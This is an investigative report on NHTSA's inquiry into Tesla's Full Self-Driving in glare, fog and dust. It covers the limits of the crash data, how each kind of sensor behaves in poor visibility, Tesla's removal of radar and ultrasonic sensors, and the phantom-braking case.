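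NHTSA redacts a field that the company claims is confidential while the agency's chief counsel considers the claim, so a redaction does not mean that NHTSA has accepted it. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal argued that NHTSA appears to have the power to reject such claims but does not use it against Tesla. They asked the agency to explain why.

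Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying FSD crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. To answer NHTSA's questions, Tesla has to search its records for crashes in which FSD was on and visibility was poor, and the search may miss a video that nobody labelled as foggy.

Tesla also relies heavily on data that its cars transmit after a crash. The senators pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, and then Tesla's automated system receives nothing. Tesla may still learn of the crash from the police, the owner or the news, but perhaps much later. One of the first four reports, number 13781-7181, is on NHTSA's list for its 2025 audit of late reporting by Tesla.

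For these reasons, the count of nine crashes is more likely to be too low than too high. It could still fall if closer study rules out one of the crashes, since companies must file reports before they have verified the details.

### Why the count gives no crash rate

The nine crashes are better evidence that a failure happens than of how often it happens. They involve at least two models and several kinds of poor visibility, so a single faulty car or camera can't explain them. NHTSA can judge the warning in each crash from the logs without knowing a national crash rate.

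To judge the size of the risk, NHTSA also needs to know how far the cars drove in poor visibility. If cars using FSD covered 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust during the period, nine crashes would mean one for every 1.1 million miles. If they covered a billion, it would be one for every 111 million. Nobody outside Tesla knows which figure is closer, and Tesla may not know either. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report mileage.

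In both of its letters to Tesla, including the one from July 2026, NHTSA asked for mileage by model and driving mode but not by visibility. Even a full answer would therefore give only an average crash rate per mile with FSD on, across all visibility conditions. That average could be low even if the risk in fog was high. NHTSA could estimate the miles driven in bad weather by matching Tesla's logs to weather records. Miles driven in low sun would be harder to estimate, because they depend on the direction of the road and the exact time of day.

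The list also leaves out cases where poor visibility didn't lead to a crash. Nobody had to file a report if FSD noticed fog, warned the driver and handed over control without a crash, or if the warning failed but the driver noticed the fog and took over in time. So the nine crashes aren't enough to calculate what share of dangerous conditions the software detects.

Crash counts are also hard to compare across carmakers. By Lambert's count, Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all reported crashes involving Level 2 systems, nearly 4,000 in total. But Lambert believes Tesla's cars also drive more miles with such systems than any other carmaker's, and NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them.

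Comparing FSD with human drivers would require crash and mileage data for people driving manually in the same glare or fog. Even on the same road, the two groups could face quite different conditions, because people may slow down, stop or stay at home in thick fog, and FSD users may switch it off in bad weather. The Standing General Order covers only crashes in which automation was on shortly before impact, so it provides no comparison group of human drivers.

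## What glare, fog and dust do to cameras, radar and lidar

Crash reports do not show how far ahead a camera can detect a stopped car in fog, or whether radar would have detected it sooner. Physics can partly answer these questions, because the effects of glare, fog and dust on light and radio waves are well understood. Experiments with cameras, radar and lidar add evidence, but most use research software, which may perform better or worse than Tesla's.

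### Glare

A camera pixel turns light into electric charge and can hold only a limited amount. Once it is full, or saturated, extra light doesn't change its reading, so a patch of saturated pixels looks white whether it covers sky, road or a truck. No processing can recover detail from such a patch, which limits how much Tesla's newer way of handling raw camera data can help with glare.

A shorter exposure keeps the pixels from filling up, but it also darkens the rest of the image. When the sun is low ahead, the vehicles in front have their shaded sides facing the camera, so the darkest parts of the image are often the important ones. A camera's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. Engineers extend this range by combining short and long exposures, but a scene that includes the sun may still exceed it.

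Stray light is a separate problem that reduces contrast. *ISETHDR* (2024), a simulation study of driving scenes with extreme contrast, attributes much of it to scattering at the edge of the lens opening and from dust and scratches on the lens. A dirty windscreen also scatters light into a camera mounted behind it. The scattered light adds brightness across the image. Suppose a car has a brightness of 100 and the road behind it 120, a difference of 20%. Stray light that adds 400 to both makes them 500 and 520, a difference of 4%. A shorter exposure scales both numbers equally, so the difference stays at 4%. Software can subtract the added brightness if it is even, but it can't subtract the random noise that the extra light adds.

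Light also bounces between the glass surfaces inside a lens. Modern coatings reflect less than 1% of it, and light has to reflect at least twice to reach the sensor this way, so each ghost image is less than a ten-thousandth as bright as its source. If the sun is 100,000 times as bright as the shaded back of a car, a ghost image just under that limit is still almost ten times as bright as the car. A bright source just outside the frame can cause flare too, according to *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency lights affect driver-assistance cameras.

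*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) describes how glare makes lane markings hard to detect when a car drives towards the sun, especially white and dashed markings. On a wet road, reflected sunlight can hide them completely.

Lidar and radar are less sensitive to glare than cameras because they emit their own signal. A lidar can filter out most light that differs in wavelength from its laser, although direct sun still adds noise and can shorten its range. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists saturation, weaker signals relative to noise, and missed targets among the effects of strong sunlight. Glare has almost no effect on radar because sunlight is very faint at the frequencies radar uses.

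It is harder to say how much glare reduces a camera system's ability to detect cars and people. *PaniCar* notes that earlier studies of lens flare mostly measured image quality, often in single images rather than video. Researchers have measured the effects of fog much more thoroughly.

### Fog: contrast and stopping distance

Fog droplets scatter some of the light on its way from an object to the camera, and they also scatter daylight into the camera from every direction. A distant car therefore fades towards the brightness of the fog itself. Its contrast falls exponentially with distance:

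C = C0 · exp(−βd)

C0 is the contrast in clear air, d is the distance in metres, and β measures how thick the fog is. If β is 0.04 per metre, each metre of fog removes about 4% of the remaining contrast. Visibility, V, is conventionally the distance at which 2% of the contrast is left, which gives V ≈ 3.9/β. Some researchers use 5% instead, which gives V ≈ 3.0/β, so their "100 metres of visibility" describes somewhat thinner fog. Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) mentions a French road standard that sets the limit at 400 metres.

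In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, the extinction coefficient β is about 0.039 per metre. A car 60 metres ahead keeps exp(−0.039 × 60), or about 10%, of its contrast. A lidar pulse crosses the same fog twice, out and back, so its echo returns with about 1% of its clear-air strength.

Suppose that car is standing still and a Tesla is approaching at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², the Tesla travels 44 metres before braking and another 60 while braking, for a total of 104 metres, slightly more than the visibility. In practice, the driver or the software may recognise the stopped car later, because at the limit of visibility it has only 2% of its contrast left. If they need 10%, they recognise it at about 59 metres, and the Tesla hits it at about 56 mph.

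Faster reactions don't solve this, because braking from 65 mph takes 60 metres even with no delay. With the 1.5-second delay, the Tesla would have to be driving at about 45 mph to stop in time. A visibility warning therefore has to come early enough for the car to slow down before there is any obstacle to detect.

### Can software make up for the lost contrast?

A camera image may still contain faint traces of a car that a person would overlook, and software can learn to use them. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) tested this in *FogDrive* with simulated driving scenes, each rendered in clear air and at three densities of fog. They scored a camera-based vehicle detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding real objects without reporting false ones. The detector scored 69.2 in clear air. The table gives its scores in fog under three approaches: training it on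 clear images, first cleaning up the foggy images with the best of three "dehazing" methods, and training it on foggy images.

| Visibility | Trained on clear images | With best dehazing | Trained on foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 165 m | 56.1 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| 100 m | 45.9 | 55.9 | 71.6 |
| 50 m | 27.2 | 43.8 | 64.7 |

This is good evidence for cameras. Most of the loss came from unfamiliarity with fog, and training removed it, while dehazing recovered only a third to a half of the loss. A company with plenty of foggy video could train its software the same way.

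The result has limits, though. The simulated fog is uniform, whereas real fog is patchy. The test covered only vehicles within 100 metres, not pedestrians. Even the specially trained detector scored lower in the thickest fog than in clear air, because light from the more distant cars was too weak to use.

The untrained detector's errors are also relevant to NHTSA's case because most of them were missed vehicles. In the thickest fog, it found only about 25% of the vehicles, down from 62% in clear air, but most of its detections were still correct. Its output on a foggy road with traffic would therefore look much like its output on a clear, empty road. Software that has to warn the driver can't rely on the list of detected objects and needs a separate measure of how far the camera can see.

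### Lidar and radar in fog

Fog weakens lidar's echoes and also adds its own. Droplets close to the sensor reflect some of each pulse straight back, and this reflection can be stronger than the one from a car. An ordinary lidar reports only the two or three strongest peaks in the light returning from each pulse, so the car may be missing from its data.

In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often fog obscures an object's reflection in lidar data. They put one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from a lidar in an outdoor car park, blew artificial fog in between, and recorded the full returning signal before the usual processing. In the thickest fog, which cut the reflections from the cars to less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the true reflection was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the pulses aimed at an object, compared with 65.8% in moderate fog.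 The team, from Keio University and Sony's semiconductor company, made the recordings to help researchers develop software that recovers the weak reflections, which suggests that future lidars may do better.

Fog scatters radar waves little because they are much longer than the droplets. A 77 GHz car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets are about 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across. Visible light and lidar pulses have wavelengths of around a thousandth of a millimetre or less, so the same droplets scatter them strongly.

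The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, publishes a standard formula for how much fog weakens radio waves. Its *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023) assumes that thick fog, with a visibility of about 50 metres, contains half a gram of liquid water per cubic metre. At 77 GHz and 10°C, the formula gives a loss of about 1.6 decibels per kilometre in this fog. Light loses about 340 decibels per kilometre in the same fog, by the contrast formula. In medium fog, with a visibility of about 300 metres, the radio loss falls to about 0.16 decibels per kilometre.

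The next table applies both formulas to a car 60 metres away. Each figure is the share of the clear-air value that remains.

| Visibility | Contrast in the camera image | Lidar echo | Radar echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 46% | 21% | More than 99% |
| 100 m | 10% | 1% | Between 96% and 99% |
| 50 m | 1% | Less than 0.01% | 96% |

A lidar can detect very weak echoes, and it needs no daylight and no contrast between the car and its background, so the lidar column does not mean that lidar is always worse than a camera in fog. But lidar's range shrinks quickly as fog thickens. In the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres.

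Rain narrows the performance gap between radar and lidar, because raindrops are millimetres wide, close to the radar's wavelength. Estimates disagree about which sensor rain affects more. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives a loss in heavy rain of 10 decibels per kilometre for radar and about 35 for lidar. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which also used ITU's models for radar, calculated a greater loss for radar than for lidar, though neither loss was large. The disagreement matters little to the investigation, because NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility leaves out ordinary rain.

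### Dust

Airborne dust reduces contrast much as fog does, but it often appears more suddenly. A truck on a dry shoulder or a gust across a field can raise a dense cloud with clear air on either side. If a system takes two or three seconds to detect poor visibility, a car at highway speed may be deep inside the cloud before the warning comes. Dust can also settle on a lens or windscreen and scatter light long after the car has left the cloud.

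Radar waves are much longer than most airborne dust grains are wide, so they pass through dust as they do through fog. *Millimeterwave Propagation through Dust* (2008), a laboratory study published by Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, states that dust and smoke are well known to weaken radar very little. The study took measurements at the short wavelengths that car radars use because, it says, few existed.

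*See Through Smoke* (2019) compared sensors on a small robot driven along a 12-metre corridor filled with artificial smoke at three densities. Even in the thinnest smoke, the lidar registered objects that did not exist and missed real ones. The ordinary camera and the depth camera also failed. A cheap radar, using software trained in clean air, mapped the corridor accurately at all three densities. A slow robot in a corridor has an easier job than a car on a highway, but smoke should affect each sensor on a car in much the same way.

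Wet dirt on a radar's cover absorbs much more of the signal than dry dust in the air does, so a car with radar also needs a way to detect when the radar is blocked.

### What radar does badly

Radar measures distance and speed very well but direction poorly. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) puts the theoretical distance resolution of a 77 GHz radar at 3.75 centimetres. A radar's angular resolution depends on its antenna's size and number of elements. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, the limit is roughly the wavelength divided by the width, or about 2.2 degrees. At 100 metres that spans 3.9 metres, which is wider than a highway lane, so a car stopped in the lane and one parked on the shoulder beside it can merge into one echo. The lidar that Ikeda and colleagues used resolves 0.1 degrees horizontally, or about 17 centimetres at the same distance.

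Stationary objects are particularly difficult for radar. Radar can easily pick out a moving car by its speed, but stationary objects all approach a moving car at the same speed, whether they are stopped trucks, bridges, signs or metal plates in the road. Older radars also have little or no vertical resolution, so they may not be able to distinguish a sign above the road from a truck on it. A car that braked for every stationary echo would brake constantly for no reason, so engineers often programmed older systems to ignore these echoes or give them little weight, which meant that the car could also ignore a real obstacle.

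Radar also picks up clutter, or echoes from things that don't matter. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023), Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues found that their radar detected raindrops as objects up to about 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain.

These weaknesses matter for the fatal crash in Arizona because a stopped Toyota and a person on foot are both hard for an older radar to pick out. Sun glare would not have affected the radar's echoes, but the software might not have acted on them.

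### Imaging radar

Imaging radar, or 4D radar, reduces several of these problems. It uses many more antenna elements and measures height as well as distance, horizontal direction and speed. Each pairing of a transmitting and a receiving antenna acts as one element, so 3 transmitters and 4 receivers give 12, while 12 transmitters and 16 receivers give 192. Finer resolution, especially in height, gives the software a better chance of separating a stopped truck from a bridge above it. In 2021, when Tesla began to drop radar, *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* still described 77 GHz radars with high vertical resolution as unavailable.

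Radar software has improved as well. The usual processing keeps only the strongest echoes, which leaves a handful of points per object. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds a neural network a compressed version of everything the radar recorded. In a test with several kinds of road user, the system scored 56.8 for cars but only 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. People reflect radar weakly, and larger objects nearby can mask them. The training data also contained few examples, so better data might raise the lower scores. For now, even a recent imaging radar is a poor substitute for a camera for detecting people.

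### Tests of the sensors side by side

In one of the more direct comparisons, Sezgin and colleagues drove an Audi Q2 towards a fixed camera, lidar and radar from 20 metres away in an indoor test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. They tested the sensors in dry air, two strengths of rain, and fog with a visibility of about 8 metres. The radar detected the car in every condition, with only slightly fewer points in fog. The lidar's detections of the ground fell from about 14,000 points to about 2,000 in fog, because droplets around the sensor blocked the pulses. The camera's object detector matched its dry-air confidence only when the car was close. Fog this thick is rare on roads, and the car never exceeded 20 km/h, so the test is a better guide to the order in which the sensors fail than to the distances at which they would fail on a highway.

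In that experiment, a common measure of contrast across the whole image was highest in daytime fog, because the fog spread the brightness values over a wider range. A warning system that relied on this measure alone would have rated the foggy images as the best. The researchers built a monitor that combined contrast with sharpness and brightness.

To study real traffic, many researchers use K-Radar, a public dataset of about 35,000 moments of driving that a car with cameras, lidar and imaging radar recorded in clear weather, fog, rain, sleet and snow. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025) used it to test a single fusion system with every combination of sensors switched on. The table gives the system's average precision in detecting cars.

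| Sensors | All weather | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.8 | No score |
| Radar | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Camera and radar | 52.7 | 57.2 |
| Camera and lidar | 76.4 | 57.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| All three | 79.3 | 65.8 |

Weather explains little of the camera's low score, since the camera alone scored just 14.9 in normal conditions. The test requires the system to place a box around each car at the right position in three dimensions, which is hard with one camera. According to the study, its camera software was also a weak point. Tesla uses several cameras and far more training data, so the score is weak evidence of how well FSD performs. Comparing lidar with radar is more useful. Lidar scored far higher overall but slightly lower in heavy snow, where the two together scored about nine points higher than either alone.

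Studies using the K-Radar dataset report contradictory results for fog. Leitgeb and colleagues list lidar systems that score between 44 and 49 for cars in fog, against 85 for their own radar system. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* lists a lidar system at 85 and a radar system at 41. The choice of software and test procedure can evidently reverse the ranking. Infineon, which makes radar chips, supported the radar study, though the sensor fusion researchers were also promoting their own system. K-Radar is also a poor guide to how much fog impairs a sensor, because radar systems score higher in its foggy scenes than in its clear ones. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute this to differences in the number and distance of cars in the scenes.

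Adding radar to cameras, as Tesla once did, has shown both large and small benefits. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports a simulation of cars that share their sensor data. Lidar and cameras scored 33 in fog, while one system with radar and cameras scored 65 in sparse fog, though the fog in the two tests may not have been equally dense. Panwar and colleagues found a much smaller gain from adding radar to cameras and lidar, from 65.5 to 66.3 in their thickest fog. Their radar covered only the area in front of the car, which contained less than half of the vehicles, and their simulator left out the data on echo strength that real systems use.

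An obscured sensor can make a system that combines several sensors perform worse. This matters to the dispute over whether extra sensors confuse the software. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the K-Radar recordings by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the camera image, then added a camera to two existing systems that used lidar and radar. The camera improved both systems when its images were clear, but when they were completely obscured, it lowered one system's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4.

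Park and colleagues then trained the software to estimate whether the camera was reliable in each part of the image, and to give the unreliable parts less weight. This returned the scores on obscured images to 59.0 and 38.4, almost exactly what the systems had achieved without a camera. The systems could fall back on lidar and radar only once the software could detect that the camera had failed.

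## How Tesla removed radar and ultrasonic sensors

From October 2014 until the spring of 2021, every new Tesla had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. Tesla then dropped radar from its new cars, two models at a time, and stopped using it in some cars that still had it. It also dropped the ultrasonic parking sensors. Some functions were unavailable for a year or more while Tesla wrote camera software to replace them.

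### What the cars carried before 2021

Tesla first used the radar only to supplement the camera, but gave it a bigger role in September 2016. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) describes a software update that would let the car brake for something the radar detected even if the camera did not. Tesla wrote that the radar's signal travelled easily through fog, dust, rain and snow, so the car should almost always brake correctly even in zero visibility. The signal could also bounce under the vehicle in front and detect another vehicle ahead of it.

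Tesla called false alarms the "big problem" in using radar to stop a car. A discarded soda can with its hollow end facing the car can look to radar like a large obstacle, and a sign above a rise in the road can appear to block the way. Tesla planned to solve this with data from its customers' cars. Each car would record where the radar would have made it brake and compare that with what the driver did. If several cars passed a sign or bridge safely, Tesla would add it to a list of objects to ignore at that location.

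A month later, Tesla announced the hardware that it said would make full self-driving possible: eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors and the radar. In the announcement, carried by The Auto Channel (2016), Tesla said the radar provided data on a "redundant wavelength" that could get through heavy rain, fog and dust. So Tesla knew long before 2021 about both radar's benefits in poor visibility and its false alarms.

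### The Model 3 and Model Y lose radar

In late May 2021, Tesla announced that Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would come without radar, starting with that month's deliveries. On an earnings call in April, Musk had described radar as one of the last "crutches", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021). In *Model Y Awarded IIHS Top Safety Pick+* (2021), Tesla later gave May as the month of the change. NHTSA used the production date instead, treating cars built from 27 April 2021 as the new version.

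The Model S, the Model X and cars for other markets kept their radar for the time being. Tesla said it had started with the Model 3 and Model Y because they were its higher-volume cars, GearBrain reported.

The new cars could do less at first. In an announcement reproduced by Electrek, Tesla said Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, would be limited to 75 mph and would leave a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. Tesla said two other features might be off at delivery: Smart Summon, which drives the car across a car park to its owner, and Emergency Lane Departure Avoidance, which steers a drifting car back into its lane.

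Tesla promised to start restoring these features within weeks, but the 75 mph limit lasted until May 2022, according to Electrek (2022). The lower speed limit and longer following distance suggest that Tesla did not yet trust the cameras to measure distance and speed as well as the radar had.

### NHTSA and the safety raters change their listings

Tesla's announcement didn't mention any change to collision warnings or emergency braking. NHTSA nevertheless removed the check marks for four features from its web pages for the radar-free cars: forward collision warning, lane departure warning, automatic emergency braking, and brake support, which adds force when the driver brakes too gently. A check mark meant that NHTSA had verified the feature, so removing one did not show that the feature was missing or had failed. Still, Electrek reported a lot of confusion about whether the cars had these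 features.

Two organisations that rate car safety reacted within days, because both require such features for their top awards. According to Krisher (2021), in *Consumer Reports yanks safety ratings from some Tesla models*, Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from the new cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, also withdrew its "Top Safety Pick+" award from them but kept it for cars with radar. David Friedman of Consumer Reports warned that a driver might count on a safety feature that wasn't there. Krisher left a message asking Tesla for comment, but the company had disbanded its media relations department.

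IIHS then tested a camera-only Model 3. In June, both organisations restored their endorsements of that model, NECN reported. David Aylor, who managed the institute's active safety tests, said performance seemed "similar for both systems", according to SlashGear's *Tesla Model 3 Re-Awarded Safety Ratings After Tesla Vision Testing*. The Model Y got the award back in December, after separate tests.

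The camera-only Model 3 did better in one category, avoiding pedestrians in daylight, where IIHS rates it "Superior" and the version with radar "Advanced", the next grade down. However, Carscoops noted that the newer cars earned their rating after a software update, so removing the radar may have had nothing to do with the improvement.

In 2026, NHTSA announced that the latest Model Y, built since 12 November 2025, had passed its newest driver-assistance tests. According to Electrek, the car passed all eight, including those for the four functions that lost their check marks in 2021.

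These results are good evidence that cameras can replace radar for emergency braking in ordinary conditions. None of the ratings covers fog, dust or blinding sun, where radar's physical advantage over cameras is clearest.

### Radar goes from the other models and from older cars

Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model S and Model X for North America in mid-February 2022, according to a Tesla support page that Gizmodo Australia quoted. During this transition, Tesla limited Autosteer to 80 mph, WhichCar reported.

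Tesla then stopped using radar in cars that still had it. Tesla's service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023) covers Model S cars from 2021 and 2022. Once these cars had software version 2022.20.9 or later, Autopilot and the safety features that had used radar data switched to camera data. Tesla told its technicians to unplug the radar, cap the connector and change the car's settings to show that it had no radar. Tesla classed the job as unrelated to safety.

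*Tesla Vision update rolls out to older models, radar plans are binned* (McDee, 2022) listed the Model X and Model Y, as well as the Model S, as receiving the software change. Teslarati also dated the rollout to August 2022. Tesla's *2021+ Model X Service Manual* describes the radar's heater as "non-functional" since the introduction of Tesla Vision.

A software update switched some cars sold with radar to a camera-only system. NHTSA's visibility investigation covers cars as far back as model year 2016, and finding a radar in a crashed car does not show that the software was using it.

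Tesla continued to work on radar. McDee reported that the company had filed for a patent on a new radar and confirmed that it was developing an imaging radar with twice the range of its existing technology. At the same time, Musk insisted that FSD would not use radar again. Tesla later fitted a newer radar to some Model S and Model X cars, but FSD does not appear to have used it. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA called the system "vision-only" and asked Tesla about the sensors in each version. Tesla's answer should establish whether FSD has used the newer radar.

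### The ultrasonic sensors

In October 2022, Tesla announced that it would remove the twelve ultrasonic sensors from its cars' bumpers. It began that month with Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America, Europe, the Middle East and Taiwan, and planned to do the same with the Model S and Model X in 2023, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot*. Tesla replaced the sensors with a neural network that uses camera images to locate objects around the car.

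That software was not ready for every task when the first of these cars reached customers. Tesla temporarily limited or disabled four functions:

- Park Assist, which warns of nearby objects at less than 5 mph;
- Autopark, which parks the car;
- Summon, which moves the car in or out of a space with nobody inside;
- Smart Summon.

Park Assist came back first, in 2023, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla restores Park Assist using vision for vehicles without ultrasonic sensors*. It could detect objects in front of and behind the car and, unlike the old version, beside it. But cars with ultrasonic sensors still seemed more accurate, and one tester saw the line marking a kerb wobble on the screen, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Introduces Vision Park Assist*.

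Cars without ultrasonic sensors didn't get Autopark until March 2024, about 17 months after Tesla announced the change, and even then Tesla seemed to have released it only to employees, according to TechRadar's *Tesla finally rolls out new Autopark feature for cars that lack ultrasonic sensors*. The article also quoted an owner who found it "way better than the old autopark".

In January 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Actually Smart Summon, Tesla's new version of Smart Summon, after reports of crashes. Electrek reported that the agency found 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with minor property damage and no injuries. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026, after Tesla made six software updates. The investigation covered cars from 2016 onwards, including many with ultrasonic sensors, so the total doesn't show whether removing the sensors caused any of the crashes.

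Losing these short-range sensors makes little difference to a car driving into fog on a highway. But with both radar and ultrasonic sensors, Tesla sold cars without the sensor before its camera software could do everything the sensor had done.

### Reported objections inside Tesla

Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of removing radar. They warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but Musk overruled them, according to the July 2026 Electrek article that also discussed the "Radar Saves Us" document.

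Electrek did not name the engineers or explain where the account came from, and the article contains no reply to it from Tesla. In private messages to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, Musk defended the decision by saying that ordinary radar made the system less safe, but he neither confirmed nor denied that engineers had opposed it.

The account is plausible because Tesla had promoted radar's ability to work in fog and dust. But an unsourced report is weak evidence of who warned whom or what data they had. NHTSA is better placed to find out because it has asked for Tesla's internal messages and test records.

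### The investigation of braking for no reason

Some owners of the new cars complained that their cars braked suddenly on the highway with nothing in the way, which drivers called "phantom braking". NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 16 February 2022. According to the opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022), owners had filed 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency estimated there were 416,000 such cars and knew of no crashes or injuries.

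Cars at highway speed typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the document that closed the case. These figures range from mild braking (10 mph over three seconds) to braking near the limit of tyres on a dry road (20 mph in one second). Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes.

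In a May 2022 letter, NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for details of all the sensors and for its tests with shadows, glare on the horizon, and cameras blocked by dirt, snow or heavy rain. The agency opened the FSD visibility case more than two years later.

NHTSA sent two more letters in 2024. In May, it requested the release date, purpose and expected effect of each software version from May 2021 to December 2023 (NHTSA, 2024). The second letter, *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (NHTSA, 2024), came in July and covered 148 clips of false slowdowns from one of Tesla's own investigations. NHTSA asked how hard and how long the car had braked in each.

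Tesla had already released two software updates to address the braking, in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

NHTSA dated its closing document 29 June 2026 and announced the closure on 2 July. By then, the case covered 695,000 cars, presumably because Tesla kept building 2022 models after the case opened. NHTSA and Tesla together had about 25,900 reports, not counting duplicates, and none involved a crash. NHTSA cited the low demonstrated hazard and did not seek a recall, but it said that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a defect.

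### Did the loss of radar cause the false braking?

NHTSA wrote that complaint and field data from Tesla showed "some behavior that aligned with" the company's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. It published no figures showing how strong the link was.

Removing radar could plausibly make unnecessary braking more common, because a dark shadow across a bright road can look like an object to a camera. The shadow returns no radar echo, so software that uses both sensors can treat the missing echo as a reason not to brake. Camera-only software has to recognise the shadow from the image.

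Complaints also rose after the change. Tesla owners filed 34 in the 22 months before November 2021 and at least 107 in the next three months, according to a Washington Post count cited in TechYes' *Tesla phantom braking nhtsa complaints investigation*. The monthly average rose from about 1.5 to about 36.

However, NHTSA dates the start of the increase to November 2021, about six months after the first radar-free cars reached customers. A growing number of these cars on the road could explain part of the delay, as could a software change in the autumn or more publicity.

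NHTSA's own totals for the 2021 and 2022 models suggest that publicity had a large effect:

| Date | Complaints to NHTSA so far | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 | |
| 16 February 2022 | 314 | 32 |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 | 40 |
| 29 June 2026 | 1,182 | 2 |

The February figure comes from the closing document and is 40 lower than the figure in the opening document. NHTSA has not explained the difference. With either figure, complaints did not slow noticeably in the eleven weeks after the investigation opened, even while Tesla was releasing its software fixes. Some owners were probably reporting earlier incidents once they heard that NHTSA was interested. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with press coverage, the opening of the case and a Tesla recall in the autumn of 2021.

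That recall concerned a different fault, in a software version Tesla sent to FSD Beta users on 23 October 2021. Two onboard computer chips could lose contact after the car woke from standby. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) explains that the neural networks then ran unevenly and could misjudge the speed of other vehicles, which triggered false collision warnings and emergency braking.

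The recall affected 11,728 cars, and Tesla began sending out a fix two days after the faulty release. All the cars had the fix by 12 November, so the fault itself can't explain the complaints that winter. But it shows that false braking can have causes unrelated to radar, and news of it may have prompted other owners to complain.

Complaints about older cars could help show whether losing radar caused the false braking. In June 2022, Electrek reported that owners of older Model 3 and Model Y cars had also noticed more false braking, especially after a software update to camera-only Autopilot in May 2021. If that update stopped older cars from using their radar, the complaints support the radar explanation. But McDee and Teslarati reported that older cars switched to cameras only in August 2022. If they are right about these models, the cars were still using radar when complaints rose, and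 another software change is the more likely cause.

NHTSA could make a better comparison among the cars it investigated, because model year 2021 includes cars that Tesla built with radar before 27 April and without it afterwards. The agency asked Tesla for every car's production date, software version and complaints. If the cars without radar braked unnecessarily much more often than the others on the same software, that would be strong evidence against removing radar. NHTSA has not published such a comparison.

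On the public evidence, removing radar probably contributed to the false braking, but nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla can tell how much. Tesla seems to have reduced the problem without bringing radar back, since reports of it have fallen substantially, though some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped reporting it.

The closure does not show that the camera-only cars detect real hazards as well as cars with radar. In May 2022, NHTSA's definition of the alleged defect included failures of emergency braking to activate. By 2024, the agency had narrowed the definition to unnecessary warnings and braking, and its closing document treated automatic emergency braking as a separate matter.

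## Tesla's arguments for cameras alone, and the replies

Tesla has defended its camera-only design since 2021, mostly in posts by Musk and in talks by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team. Most of their arguments are about whether a car can eventually drive itself without radar or lidar. NHTSA is asking a narrower question about what supervised FSD does when its cameras lose their view. Tesla could be right that cameras will eventually be enough and still have a defect in the cars on the road now.

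### People drive with their eyes

At a conference in January 2026, an audience member asked why Tesla was so sure that cameras were enough. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, replied that many people had driven to the venue with their eyes. He called self-driving an AI problem, not a sensor problem. He said that cameras already supply enough information, and that engineers needed other sensors around 2008 only because the AI of the time could not extract it.

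Musk has argued the same for years. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he reasoned that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution to self-driving. Roads, signs and brake lights are designed for drivers who can see. In a June 2026 talk, Elluswamy stressed that a computer, unlike a person, never gets distracted. A car that sees no better than a person could therefore still crash less often.

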